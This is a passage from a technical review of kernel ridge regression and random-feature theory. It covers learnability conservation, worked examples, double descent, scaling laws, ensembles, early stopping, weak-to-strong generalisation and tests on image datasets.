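The scatter follows by differentiation. Increasing λ_j changes u_iᵀA⁻¹u_i at the rate −(u_iᵀA⁻¹u_j)², and we know that the average of u_iᵀA⁻¹u_i is 1/(λ_i + κ). For i ≠ j, the average of T_ij² is therefore L_i² dκ/dλ_j. Differentiating the equation for κ gives dκ/dλ_j, and the result is

average of T_ij² = L_i² (1 − L_j)² / (n − Σ_m L_m²)

The variance of T_ii has the same form, with j = i. Summing over i gives the extra error that v_j causes across all the fitted coefficients. Adding the squared error from the part of v_j that the model misses on average gives a total of (1 − L_j)² v_j² times the overfitting coefficient. Label noise acts like a target component with eigenvalue zero, so it has L = 0 and contributes σ² to the second bracket.

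### A budget of n

The sum of the T_ii needs neither the Gaussian assumption nor an average over training sets. If μ_1, …, μ_n are the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, then

Σ_i T_ii = Σ_a μ_a/(μ_a + δ)

Each of the n terms on the right is at most 1, so the learnabilities sum to at most n. At zero ridge, with K invertible, they sum to exactly n, which is the conservation law. It holds for every kernel and training set, and for any complete set of orthonormal functions in place of the eigenfunctions. The learnability of a general target f with mean square 1 is E_x[f(x) f̂(x)], where f̂ is the function fitted to noiseless samples of f. *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (Simon, 2021) describes the law as a budget of one unit per training example, divided among the eigenfunctions.

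The law implies that no kernel does well on every target. At zero ridge, all kernels have the same total learnability over a complete set of targets, so a kernel can improve on some targets only by doing worse on others. Simon and colleagues also prove that, for a given training set, increasing λ_i can't lower the learnability of φ_i or raise that of any other eigenfunction, and that adding a training example never lowers the learnability of any eigenfunction.

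They then use the law to show that the parity function, the product of d inputs that are each +1 or −1, is hard to learn. When d is odd, there are 2^(d−1) products of an odd number of coordinates, and for the kernel of a fully connected network, the full product has the lowest learnability among them. Its learnability is therefore at most n/2^(d−1). The test error on a target of mean square 1 is at least (1 − L)², where L is the target's learnability, so the error on parity is at least (1 − n/2^(d−1))². For d = 31, it takes at least 2²⁹ examples, over 500 million, to reduce the error to a quarter of the error from always predicting zero.

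The approximate equations add how the budget grows. As n increases by one, L_i rises by about

L_i(1 − L_i) / (Σ_j L_j(1 − L_j) + δ/κ)

so the new example mostly helps eigenfunctions that the model has half learned. The term δ/κ is the share that goes to the ridge.

### A worked example

Suppose λ_i = v_i² = i^−2, with 100 training examples, no noise and a ridge near zero. The target's mean square is Σ i^−2 = π²/6 ≈ 1.645, which is also the test error of always predicting zero.

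The equation for κ becomes Σ_i 1/(1 + κi²) = 100. This sum has a closed form, which for small κ is π/(2√κ) − 1/2 up to a negligible error, so

κ = (π/201)² ≈ 0.000244

The learnabilities are L_i = 1/(1 + (i/64)²), to a good approximation:

| Eigenfunction i | Learnability | Gain from one more example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.0005 |
| 64 | 0.50 | 0.0050 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.0017 |

The transition from learned to unlearned is gradual. The first 64 eigenfunctions account for about half of the budget of 100, and the first 100 account for about 64. Eigenfunctions beyond the hundredth account for the other 36.

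Σ L_i² is about 49.75, so the overfitting coefficient is 100/(100 − 49.75) ≈ 1.99. The second bracket is 0.0123. The test error is their product, 0.0244, which is about 1.5% of the target's mean square. A model that fitted the first 100 eigenfunctions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an error of 0.00995, so learning from random examples gives an error about 2.5 times as large.

The result equals nκ, as it does for any set of eigenvalues when v_i² = λ_i and σ² = δ. In this case, Williams's Gaussian process describes the task correctly, because a function drawn from that process has coefficients with variance λ_i.

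With noise of variance 0.1 and still no ridge, the test error in the example rises to 0.223. The best ridge is δ = 0.1, equal to the noise variance, which lowers the test error to 0.163. The train error is then 0.062, below the noise level, so even the best model fits some of the noise.

If the target is instead φ_10 alone, with mean square 1, the formula gives a test error of 1.35 with one example, 1.56 with three and 1.44 with five. The error falls below 1, the error from predicting zero, only at ten examples. It is higher before then because the model fits the examples partly with eigenfunctions that have larger eigenvalues, which aren't in the target. Simon and colleagues show that the error for φ_i at first rises with n if λ_i < Σ_j λ_j² / (2(Σ_j λ_j + δ)). Every kernel has targets that meet this condition, whereas double descent requires a sharp drop in the eigenvalues. Three examples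 are too few to expect the formula to be accurate, but Simon and colleagues' experiments confirmed the initial slope.

### Power laws

Suppose that λ_i = i^−α with α > 1, that v_i² = i^−β with β > 1, and that there is no noise or ridge. For large n, κ is small and we can replace the sums by integrals. Substituting t = κ^(1/α) i in the first equation gives

n ≈ κ^(−1/α) ∫ dt/(1 + t^α) = C κ^(−1/α), with C = (π/α)/sin(π/α)

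where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. So κ ≈ (C/n)^α, and the eigenfunction with learnability 1/2 is number κ^(−1/α) = n/C. With α = 2 this is 2n/π, or about 64 at n = 100. The same substitution gives Σ L_i² ≈ n(1 − 1/α), so the overfitting coefficient tends to α. The second bracket becomes

Σ_i (1 − L_i)² i^−β ≈ κ^((β−1)/α) ∫ t^(2α−β)/(1 + t^α)² dt

The integral is a constant, and κ^((β−1)/α) is proportional to n^−(β−1). Hence

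test error ∝ n^−(β−1)

The model learns a number of eigenfunctions proportional to n, and the target's mean square in the remaining ones falls as n^−(β−1). In the example, β = 2 and the error is π²n/(2n + 1)², or about 2.47/n. The eigenvalue exponent α affects only the constant, as long as β < 2α + 1. For a larger β, the integral diverges at t = 0, which corresponds to the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues. Their small remaining errors then dominate, and the test error can't fall faster than n^−2α, however fast the target's coefficients fall. *More Is Better*, by Simon and colleagues, proves these statements about the formula, with error terms.

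Noise whose variance σ² stays fixed as n grows changes the rate. Without a ridge, the test error levels off at ασ², which is (α − 1)σ² above the unavoidable error. With a ridge that makes the model learn about m eigenfunctions, the missing part of the target is of order m^−(β−1) and the fitted noise is of order σ²m/n. These balance at m of order n^(1/β), which leaves an excess error of order n^(−(β−1)/β). For α = β = 2 this is n^(−1/2), compared with n^−1 without noise. The general rate agrees with the rate n^(−2r/(2r+γ)) in the worst-case bounds, with γ = 1/α and r = (β − 1)/2α. As Barzilai and Shamir note, Hugo Cui and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that theorists had obtained different rates with and without noise, and the formula gives both.

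A ridge doesn't always help when the targets are noisy. At large n, the best ridge is essentially zero if and only if σ² is at most (β − α)/(α(α − 1)) times the test error without noise or ridge (Simon and colleagues). With α = 2 and β = 3, interpolation is optimal if the noise variance is no more than half that error. With α = β, any noise makes a positive ridge optimal. If σ² stays fixed as n grows, it eventually exceeds the limit for any α and β, because the noiseless error shrinks.

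### From Gaussian processes to tangent kernels

Peter Sollich first derived the formula in 2001, for Gaussian process regression in which the assumed process doesn't match the task. His derivation built on his own and Manfred Opper's work from the late 1990s. Blake Bordelon, Abdulkadir Canatar and Cengiz Pehlevan derived the formula again in 2020 and applied it to the neural tangent kernel. One of their two derivations used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over randomness that isn't rigorous but is often exact. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan developed this work further in 2021, and Bruno Loureiro and colleagues extended the result to other convex loss functions.

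Two years after their tangent kernel paper, Arthur Jacot and colleagues used random matrix theory instead. They stated the Gaussian assumption openly and bounded the remaining errors, but the bounds become infinite as the ridge goes to zero. Simon and colleagues contributed the conservation law and a linear-algebra derivation of the test error in terms of learnabilities. They also note that statisticians had been deriving equivalent equations for linear regression, and that the two groups were largely unaware of each other's work. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) also treats generalisation in the lazy regime as a question of how well the kernel's spectrum matches the target.

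### From formula to theorem

Cheng and Montanari (2022), in *Dimension free ridge regression*, proved that the formula holds up to a factor close to 1. Earlier proofs allowed an additive error, so they were uninformative when the test error was smaller than the allowed error. Cheng and Montanari's result also covers infinitely many features, with a fixed data distribution and growing n. Up to logarithmic factors, the relative error is of order n^(−1/2) for the part of the test error due to the target and n^(−1) for the part due to noise.

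Their theorem makes two restrictive assumptions. The eigenfunction values must either be independent with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, or jointly satisfy a similar concentration property. This rules out most nonlinear kernels on the sphere. The sum Σ_i v_i²/λ_i² must also be finite, which is a much stronger condition than finite norm. In the worked example that sum is Σ i², which is infinite.

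Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, removed both restrictions. Their target only needs a finite mean square and a limit on how fast its higher moments grow. For the kernel, they split the eigenfunctions at some index m and impose a different condition on each side:

- The first m must have light enough tails that weighted sums and quadratic expressions in them stay near their averages. They don't have to be independent.
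- The rest of the kernel matrix must be close to a multiple of the identity. The individual eigenfunctions beyond m may be as irregular as they like.

Mei and colleagues had used similar conditions, but they also needed a gap in the spectrum, with m much smaller than n. The theorem doesn't need this gap, so it also covers sample sizes near d, d² and so on, where a whole group of eigenfunctions is only partly learned and the error can peak.

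For uniform data on the sphere in d dimensions, the relative error is of order

√(d^(ℓ−1)/n) + √(n/d^(ℓ+1))

up to logarithms, where ℓ is the integer closest to log n/log d. At worst this is about d^(−1/4). Misiakiewicz and Saeed simulated d = 24 with noise of variance 0.1, no ridge, three kernels and up to 20,000 examples. The formula followed the average error over 50 runs closely, including several peaks, and it did so even at small n. At n = 20,000 the expression above is about 0.4 before any constants, so the theorem guarantees much less than the simulations show.

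The guarantee is also weak at zero ridge when the eigenvalues decay quickly. The error bound contains the inverse sixth power of δ + Σ_(i>m) λ_i, and m has to be well above n for eigenvalues like i^−2. In the worked example, this makes the sum less than 0.01 and the bound more than 10¹², so the theorem wouldn't establish the figure of 0.024 even if the eigenfunctions were Gaussian.

The same theorem justifies a way of estimating test error without knowing any eigenvalues or coefficients. Since κ ≈ 1/Tr((K + δI_n)⁻¹), multiplying the train error by (nκ/δ)² gives

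n · yᵀ(K + δI_n)⁻² y / [Tr((K + δI_n)⁻¹)]²

Statisticians have called this quantity generalised cross-validation since the 1970s. Misiakiewicz and Saeed prove that, under the same conditions, it is close to the true test error for all ridges in a range that includes zero, so minimising it gives a nearly optimal ridge.

Barzilai and Shamir derived upper bounds instead of an exact formula, which let them make weaker assumptions. They mainly require that, at every input, certain sums of squared eigenfunctions are at most a constant factor larger than their averages. Kernels that depend on the dot product of inputs on a sphere, including tangent kernels, meet this condition. The bounds apply to any ridge, noise level, input dimension and sample size. With a fixed dimension and no ridge, they show that the part of the error due to the target goes to zero and that the part due to noise can't grow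 too quickly. But the bounds hold only up to constant factors, so they are too loose to distinguish a test error of 0.024 from one of 0.05.

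## Calculating average test error with a finite number of random features

The infinite-width formula uses the eigenvalues of a fixed kernel. A network with k frozen neurons also performs kernel ridge regression, but its kernel K̂ and the eigenvalues of K̂ change with every draw of the neurons. Simon and colleagues apply the infinite-width formula to K̂ as if its eigenvalues were known, then average over the neurons. The resulting formula depends only on n, k, δ, σ², the λ_i and the v_i, and again has no unspecified constants.

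### A kernel with random eigenvalues

The factorisation of the feature matrix gives

K̂(x, x') = φ(x)ᵀ Λ̃ φ(x'), with Λ̃ = Λ^(1/2) (ZZᵀ/k) Λ^(1/2)

where φ(x) is the list of all eigenfunction values at x. At infinite width Λ̃ is Λ. At finite width its eigenvalues are random, and its eigenvectors mix the φ_i with one another. Under the Gaussian universality assumption the mixing does no harm, because rotating a list of independent standard Gaussian numbers gives another such list. So the equation for κ still holds, with Λ̃ in place of Λ:

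Tr[Λ̃(Λ̃ + κI)⁻¹] + δ/κ = n

The trace still has to be averaged over the neurons, and for this the infinite-width argument works a second time. Z has one column per neuron, just as Φ has one row per training input. The matrix inside the trace is therefore the one that describes kernel ridge regression with k "samples" (the neurons) and a ridge of kκ. If the entries of Z are also independent Gaussians, its average is diagonal with entries λ_i/(λ_i + γ), where γ is the effective ridge of this second problem. (This γ is a threshold and has nothing to do with the exponent γ that summarised the effective dimension.) The two equations are

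Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + γ) + δ/κ = n

Σ_i λ_i/(λ_i + γ) + kκ/γ = k

κ keeps one of its old meanings: it is still close to 1/Tr((K̂ + δI_n)⁻¹), which we can compute from the training inputs. But γ now separates learned eigenfunctions from unlearned ones, so the learnability is L_i = λ_i/(λ_i + γ). The second equation rearranges to κ = γ(1 − Σ_i L_i/k), so γ is always the larger of the two. If we widen the network at a fixed ridge, γ falls and κ rises until they meet at the infinite-width value.

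### The error formula

Simon and colleagues' formula for the test error rearranges to

test error = n/(n − Σ_i [L_i² + sL_i(1 − L_i)]) · [Σ_i ((1 − L_i)² + sL_i(1 − L_i)) v_i² + σ²]

with

s = Σ_j L_j(1 − L_j) / (k − Σ_j L_j²)

With s = 0 this is the infinite-width formula. The new terms arise because the prediction for fixed neurons, averaged over training sets, still depends on which neurons we drew. For a target φ_i, it varies between draws by a mean square of sL_i(1 − L_i). The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so this amount is added to each squared learnability and squared miss in the infinite-width formula. For large k, s shrinks like 1/k. The train error is again (δ/(nκ))² times the test error.

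The derivation isn't rigorous, because it treats the averages over Z as exact and assumes that traces stay close to their averages. Simon and colleagues tested the formula on Gaussian data with λ_i = v_i² = i^−1.5, noise of variance 0.5, and n and k between 10 and 10,000. The measured errors followed the predictions closely at both small and large ridges, as they did for ReLU features on images.

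### Two projections

Both equations bound the total learnability. The first implies that Σ_i L_i is at most n and the second that it is at most k, so

Σ_i L_i ≤ min(n, k)

with equality as the ridge goes to zero. A network of k neurons can only output combinations of those k neurons, so fitting it first projects the target onto a k-dimensional space of functions. The n training points then determine only n numbers about the target, which amounts to a second projection, onto an n-dimensional space. The two projections together have rank min(n, k).

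The bound holds exactly for any draw of the neurons, without a Gaussian assumption. The identity behind the conservation law also holds for K̂. The matrix of K̂ has at most min(n, k) non-zero eigenvalues, and each contributes at most 1 to the sum.

### Double descent in the worked example

Take λ_i = v_i² = i^−2 again, with 100 training examples, no noise and a ridge near zero. When v_i² = λ_i the formula simplifies to

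test error = mγ · max(n, k)/|n − k|, with m = min(n, k)

where γ solves Σ_i L_i = m, which gives γ = (π/(2m + 1))² almost exactly. The last column gives the formula's error when we choose the best ridge for each width.

| Width k | Test error, ridge near 0 | Test error, best ridge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.249 | 0.246 |
| 50 | 0.097 | 0.072 |
| 90 | 0.27 | 0.051 |
| 100 | diverges | 0.049 |
| 110 | 0.27 | 0.046 |
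| 200 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| infinite | 0.024 | 0.024 |

The middle column shows double descent. Error falls until k is about 50, rises without limit as k approaches 100, and falls again. Any network with at least 134 neurons has lower error than the best one with fewer than 100.

Below the peak there are more equations than output weights. The part of the target that k neurons can't represent has mean square kγ, or about 2.47/k. It distorts the least-squares fit as label noise would, which multiplies the error by n/(n − k). Between k = 50 and k = 90 its mean square falls from 0.048 to 0.027, but the multiplier grows from 2 to 10.

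At k = n the network has just enough output weights to fit every label, and usually only one choice of weights does so. These weights are often very large, because some combinations of the neurons are nearly zero at all the training points. Above the peak, many choices of weights fit the labels, and taking the ridge to zero gives the one with the smallest weights. The learnabilities no longer change with k, since they already sum to their limit of 100. Adding neurons only reduces the dependence on the particular neurons drawn, and the error falls like k/(k − 100).

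The simplified formula is symmetric in n and k, so more data can also increase the test error. With 100 neurons and no ridge, a network's error rises from 0.097 with 50 examples to 0.27 with 90.

Simon and colleagues show that at a fixed ridge, adding neurons or data always reduces the error of the prediction averaged over random draws of the neurons and training set. Any rise in test error must therefore come from variation between draws. They also prove that with no ridge, if either the number of neurons or the number of training examples is fixed and the other grows, the test error given by the formula never rises once the growing number exceeds the fixed one.

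### What the ridge does to the peak

A ridge removes the peak because it penalises the very large weights that cause it. At n = k, the peak's height grows like δ^(−1/2) as the ridge δ shrinks. In the example, the height is about 1.9 at δ = 10⁻⁶ and 19 at δ = 10⁻⁸, compared with an error of 1.645 for always predicting zero.

The best ridge in the example has a simple form. Minimising the formula over δ gives

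δ = π²/(4k) ≈ 2.47/k

and the error at that ridge is approximately

(π²/4)(1/n + 1/k)

The best ridge nearly equals the mean square of the part of the target that k neurons can't represent. At infinite width, the best ridge for this kind of target was the noise variance. In a finite network, the unrepresentable part acts as noise, even though the labels are exact.

The ridge matters more when the labels themselves are noisy. With σ² = 0.3 and no ridge, the test error is 0.52 for a network with 20 neurons and 0.62 for an infinitely wide one, because the small width limits how much noise the network can fit. A ridge of δ = 0.3 lowers the infinitely wide network's error to 0.40, of which 0.3 is unavoidable label noise.

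### More neurons and more data

Simon and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If E(n, k, δ) is the error given by the formula, then for any eigenvalues, any target and any noise level,

min over δ of E(n', k', δ) ≤ min over δ of E(n, k, δ) whenever n' ≥ n and k' ≥ k

The inequality is strict if n or k increases and Σ_i λ_i v_i² is positive, meaning that the kernel can represent some of the target.

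If we add neurons or data, then for any ridge on the smaller problem, some ridge on the larger one does better. To prove this for neurons, suppose we add neurons and raise the ridge δ so that γ, and hence every L_i, stays the same. This is always possible, because κ = γ(1 − Σ_i L_i/k) grows with k, and δ = κ(n − Σ_i L_i) grows with it. The error formula then depends on k only through s, which falls as k grows. If we add data instead, we can raise δ so that both γ and κ stay the same. Then only the factor in front of the bracket changes, and it falls as n grows.

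A finite network's prediction, averaged over training sets and neurons, is Σ_i L_i v_i φ_i, which is also the average prediction of an infinitely wide network with effective ridge γ. The random choice of neurons adds noise around this average. Widening the network while holding γ fixed reduces the noise without changing the average.

Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues had proved that more features help when all the eigenvalues are equal, and had conjectured the general case. The theorem is proved for the formula, so it applies to actual networks only as far as the formula does. It also requires the ridge to be tuned separately for each network size, because otherwise the peak can appear. The theorem doesn't give the size of the improvement, which in the example is about 1% between 1,000 neurons and 1,100.

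### From special cases to a theorem

Theorists solved several special cases before reaching the general formula. In 2019 Song Mei and Andrea Montanari calculated the exact limiting errors of random feature regression, including the double descent curve, for inputs spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere, with n, k and d growing in proportion. In this limit the model learns the constant part of the target fully, the linear part partially and nothing of higher degree. Simon and colleagues expect their formula to agree with this result, though they haven't checked the algebra. Their formula does reproduce the later theorem by Mei and colleagues, in which n and k grow as different powers of d. In 2022 Alexander Maloney, Daniel Roberts and James Sully solved the noiseless, ridgeless case with v_i² = λ_i, which is the case in the worked example. Francis Bach solved the ridgeless case for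 general targets a year later.

In *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression*, Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz (2024) proved that the general formula holds for actual random feature models, as Simon and colleagues had conjectured. Their theorem doesn't need n, k and d to grow together. When n and k are large enough, the test error (averaged over label noise) is close to the formula's value with high probability over one draw of the inputs and neurons. In typical settings, the relative difference is at most of order n^(−1/2) + k^(−1/2), ignoring logarithms.

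The theorem assumes that quadratic expressions in the φ_i(x) stay close to their averages, much as in Cheng and Montanari's theorem. The same expressions in the ζ_i(w) must also stay close to their averages. Many nonlinear models don't meet these conditions. Defilippis and colleagues expect that the methods Misiakiewicz and Saeed used for kernels would extend the result to inputs and weights on a sphere, but they leave that to future work.

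The theorem also requires a positive ridge, and its guarantee weakens as the ridge shrinks. It therefore doesn't cover the ridgeless column of the table, which rests on the heuristic derivation and the simulations. At a positive ridge, it does make the more-is-better theorem relevant to actual networks, but if the predicted gain from extra neurons is smaller than the approximation error, the two theorems together don't establish that the wider network is better.

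### Scaling laws and the number of features

In large neural networks, test error tends to fall as a power of the number of weights and of the amount of data. Random feature regression has such laws too, and here we can derive them. Suppose λ_i = i^−α and v_i² = i^−β, and recall that r = (β − 1)/2α measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel, with r above 1/2 meaning a finite norm. The model learns roughly the first N eigenfunctions, where N is the smallest of three numbers: the sample size n, the width k and the number of eigenvalues above δ/n, which is (n/δ)^(1/α). The result of Defilippis and colleagues then amounts to an excess error, meaning the test error minus σ², of order

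N^(−2α·min(r, 1)) + (N/k) N^(−2α·min(r, 1/2)) + σ²N/n

The first term is the error from the part of the target that the model doesn't learn, the second is the variation between random draws of the neurons, and the third is the error from fitting noise. If k is much smaller than n, more data eventually stops helping because N can't exceed k. If k is at least n and the ridge is tiny, N is about n and the last term stops shrinking, as it does at infinite width.

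For noisy labels the best N balances the first and last terms, and the second term then determines how wide the network must be. Defilippis and colleagues find that the smallest width that achieves the best rate is n to the power

1 − α·min(2r, 1)/(2α·min(r, 1) + 1)

For α = 4 and r = 1/2 this is n^0.2, whereas Rudi and Rosasco's guarantee for ordinary sampling needed n^0.8. The new exponent equals the one for matched sampling, in which neurons are drawn according to their scores, because under the concentration assumption nearly all neurons have about the same score and ordinary sampling is already close to matched sampling. Rudi and Rosasco's guarantee also covers models in which a few rare neurons matter a great deal, and for those the smaller width may not be enough.

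If r is below 1/2, a small width can also replace the ridge. If we add noise to the worked example, where α = β = 2, a network with about √n neurons and almost no ridge reaches the best rate of n^(−1/2), because it is too narrow to fit much of the noise.

### One large network or several small ones

Another way to reduce the scatter between draws is to train M networks with different random neurons on the same data and average their predictions. Averaging leaves the average prediction unchanged and divides the scatter's contribution to the error by M. But with a fixed total number of neurons, each network has to be smaller. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single large network is then always best, if we tune the ridge in each case. When we adjust the ridge to hold the average prediction fixed, making one network M times wider reduces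 the scatter by more than averaging M networks does. Like the more-is-better theorem, this result is a proof about the formula.

For the worked example, their formula gives the following errors for 1,000 neurons in total, at the best ridge:

| Networks | Neurons in each | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.036 |

Adding more networks of 50 neurons to the ensemble can't bring the error below 0.032. An ensemble of infinitely many, with almost no ridge, has the same error as one infinitely wide network with a ridge of about 0.048. That ridge is too large for this noiseless task.

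Splitting a fixed number of neurons among several networks increases the error only slightly as long as every network has many more neurons than there are examples. Ruben and colleagues show that in this case, with a small ridge and no noise, the error depends on the number and size of the networks only through the total number of neurons, up to smaller terms. An ensemble may still be the practical choice because its networks can be trained in parallel. On an image task, ensembles also came close to their best error over a wider range of ridges, which helps when tuning is difficult.

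When the networks are much narrower than n, how fast the error falls depends on the target. Suppose each network's width grows in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power ℓ between 0 and 1. For targets with r below 1/2, the exponent at which the error falls is proportional to ℓ, so the error falls more slowly when added neurons go into extra networks instead of wider ones. This effect is weaker for smoother targets. With α = 1.5 and r = 0.8, the exponent is 1.26 at ℓ = 0.53 and only rises to 1.5 at ℓ = 1.

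### Fluctuations around a fixed training set

All these formulas average over the data or assume that a single draw of it is typical. *Loop Corrections in Random Feature Models* instead fixes the training set and averages only over the neurons, without treating the eigenfunctions as Gaussian. It expands the error in powers of the difference between K̂ and its mean. The mean kernel gives a baseline, and the covariances of K̂ give a correction of order 1/k. For a fixed positive ridge and under conditions on the moments of K̂, the paper proves that the remainder is of order k^(−3/2).

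The correction to the train error depends only on how the kernel fluctuates among training inputs. The test error also depends on how those fluctuations correlate with fluctuations of the kernel between training and test inputs. In general, even the full distribution of the training kernel matrix does not determine these correlations. In a numerical test, dropping these mixed terms made the prediction of test error fail but did not affect the train error correction.

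The accuracy of the expansion depends on the size of the fluctuation after multiplication by (G + δI_n)⁻¹, where G is the mean kernel matrix, so a small ridge δ can make the expansion inaccurate even at a large width. In the worked example, the expansion is similarly inaccurate when the number of neurons k is close to 100. For k above 100 and no ridge, the error is 0.0244 × (1 + 100/k + (100/k)² + …). Stopping at the 1/k term gives 0.0269 at 1,000 neurons, where the full formula gives 0.0271. At 110 neurons it gives 0.047, where the full formula gives 0.27.

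### Error during training

Ridge regression describes the end of training. During training with unlimited data, the error along φ_i decays exponentially. *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression* (Kramp, Lindner and Helias, 2026) uses methods from statistical physics to calculate how the error changes with n examples when training is noisy, for example because each step adds random noise to the weights. The model and the target share the same finite set of Gaussian features, so the calculation leaves out the random projection onto k neurons.

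The model still learns eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues first, but it learns all of them more slowly than the simple exponentials predict. With a finite sample, the eigenfunctions overlap on the training points, so the remaining error along the slowly learned ones interferes with learning the others. The average prediction improves throughout training, but the accumulated effect of the perturbations also grows. Test error therefore falls and then rises, so there is a best time to stop training.

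Kramp and colleagues derive this time for strong noise. If the loss is half the sum of squared errors, λ_i falls like i^−α, v_i² is proportional to λ_i, and the kicks have variance 2T per unit of time, the best stopping time is

(α − 1)/(2αT)

The best stopping time doesn't depend on the amount of data or the number of features, and for α = 2 it is 1/(4T). Every example adds to the gradient under this loss, so a larger dataset speeds up learning and leaves less error at that time. The error at the best stopping time falls like (n/T)^(−(α−1)/α), apart from a correction for the finite number of features. Simulations with 100 examples and 100 features agreed with the predicted stopping times, but the correction to the error was too large to ignore at that size. The calculation relies on a Gaussian approximation that should become exact for large systems, and isn't a rigorous proof.

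### A student that outperforms its teacher

Early stopping also allows a wide network to outperform a narrow one whose outputs it is trained on. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the term weak-to-strong generalisation in December 2023 for cases in which a strong model, trained only on labels from a weaker one, does better than its teacher. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a case that Medvedev and colleagues had studied a year earlier. The teacher has k random features and fits the true target with unlimited data. The student is infinitely wide and trains by gradient descent from zero on unlimited data labelled only by the teacher.

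A student can have a smaller error than its teacher because much of the teacher's error can lie along eigenfunctions other than the target. Let the target be a single eigenfunction φ_i with mean square 1. The teacher's best fit p is the projection of φ_i onto the functions that its neurons can produce. If p has mean square L, the teacher's error is 1 − L by Pythagoras. Because p is a projection, E[p·φ_i] = E[p²] = L, so the component of p along φ_i is L times φ_i. The rest of p, with mean square L(1 − L), lies along other eigenfunctions. For example, if L = 0.9, the teacher's error is 0.1. Of this, 0.01 lies along φ_i, where the teacher's output is slightly too small, and 0.09 lies along other eigenfunctions. A student that copied only the component along φ_i would have an error of 0.01, the square of the teacher's.

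The student can't directly separate φ_i from the rest of the teacher's output, but gradient descent learns eigenfunctions with larger eigenvalues first. The teacher's spurious components lie mostly along eigenfunctions with eigenvalues around γ or below. If λ_i is well above γ, early stopping lets the student learn φ_i without copying much of the rest.

For a 50-neuron teacher learning the target φ_10, with the eigenvalues of the worked example, Oliveira and Paquette's formula gives a teacher error of 0.088. The student's error at the best stopping time is about 0.017, which is roughly a fifth of the teacher's error and twice its square (0.008). The student can't completely separate the spurious components from the target because they are concentrated around the 32nd eigenfunction, which is too close to the tenth.

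The separation is cleaner on a high-dimensional sphere, where the eigenvalues fall into widely spaced groups. For ReLU neurons and a linear target, a teacher with d² neurons has an error of order 1/d, and a student stopped at the right time has an error of order 1/d². No stopping time can improve on the square of the teacher's error for any target of mean square 1. Oliveira and Paquette prove this bound for their formula, and Medvedev and colleagues had proved the corresponding bound for the actual student. The result that ReLU students reach this bound assumes Gaussian universality for the two-stage training, which simulations support but nobody has proved.

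The advantage disappears if the student trains for too long, because it then reproduces the teacher exactly. It can also shrink when the target has parts of several degrees. By the time the student has learned a high-degree part, it has also copied spurious components that stopping earlier would have kept out of the low-degree part, so no single stopping time suits both.

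## Testing the predictions on image data

The error formulas require the eigenvalues λ_i and the target coefficients v_i. For image data, researchers have to estimate both from a finite set of images, because no formula describes the distribution that photographs come from. A mismatch between predicted and measured error could therefore come from the estimates or from the formulas.

### Data with known eigenfunctions

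In *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Simon and colleagues began with data whose symmetry fixes the eigenfunctions: evenly spaced points on the circle, the corners of a cube, and the sphere. Using the tangent kernel of a ReLU network with four hidden layers, they set each target to a single eigenfunction and measured its learnability and test error as n grew. The results closely matched the predictions, both for the kernel and for trained networks with 500 neurons in each layer. In one experiment, the agreement held for networks with as few as 20 neurons per layer. On a circle of ten points, the learnabilities added up to n exactly for the kernel and approximately for the networks.

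They then tested the predictions on two-class subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, estimating the eigenvalues and coefficients from a large sample of training images. The predictions again matched the results.

Another test, on two-class MNIST, varied the ridge δ. When the ridge is large, κ is close to δ/n, so training sets of different sizes should give nearly the same error at the same δ/n. As δ/n shrinks, κ levels off at its ridgeless value, which is lower for larger n, so the error curves for different n should separate once δ/n reaches that value. The measured curves behaved this way. Nakkiran and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in trained networks, with training time in the role of n/δ.

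### Random ReLU neurons on CIFAR-10

The finite-width formula must account for randomness in both the neurons and the images. *More Is Better*, by Simon and colleagues, tests it on CIFAR-10 images divided into things one can ride (airplanes, cars, horses, ships and trucks), labelled +1, and things one can't (birds, cats, deer, dogs and frogs), labelled −1. They drew 256 training images and fitted the output weights of random ReLU neurons, varying the width and the ridge and averaging over 45 trials. To make the predictions, they computed the infinite-width ReLU kernel on 30,000 images and diagonalised the resulting matrix, the largest that fitted on one graphics processor.

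The measured train and test errors closely followed the formula. At the best ridge, the test error fell steadily as the network widened, as the more-is-better theorem predicts. The formula also held at a fixed width of 256 as the number of images varied. This agreement is the main evidence that the Gaussian universality assumption introduces little error here.

The sample used to estimate the eigenvalues was more than a hundred times larger than the training set. The size matters because a kernel matrix gives poor estimates of all but the largest eigenvalues.

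### Why diagonalising the kernel matrix misleads

The direct method starts with the matrix K of kernel values between all N available images. The eigenvalues of K/N estimate the λ_i. The eigenvectors, scaled to mean square 1, estimate the values of the φ_i at the images. Multiplying each scaled eigenvector's entries by the labels and averaging over the images estimates the corresponding v_i.

The N eigenvalues of K/N add up to the average of K(x_i, x_i), which is close to the sum of all the infinitely many λ_i. Together they therefore overestimate the sum of the first N λ_i by roughly the sum of the rest.

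Simon and colleagues showed the size of the problem with 2,000 synthetic examples and three million eigenfunctions, setting λ_i = i^−1.1 and v_i² = i^−1.3. The eigenvalues beyond the 2,000th add up to about 2.4, or 29% of the total. Spread evenly over the 2,000 estimates, that adds 0.0012 to each, about five times the true 2,000th eigenvalue of 0.00023, so the estimated spectrum is too flat. A straight line fitted on logarithmic axes gave an exponent of 0.90 instead of 1.1, which is impossible for any kernel with a finite average on the diagonal because the eigenvalues would have an infinite sum. The estimated coefficients instead fall too fast, with an exponent of 1.37 rather than 1.3, because the true target has about 8% of its mean square beyond the 2,000th eigenfunction and the estimates have to fit all of it into the first 2,000.

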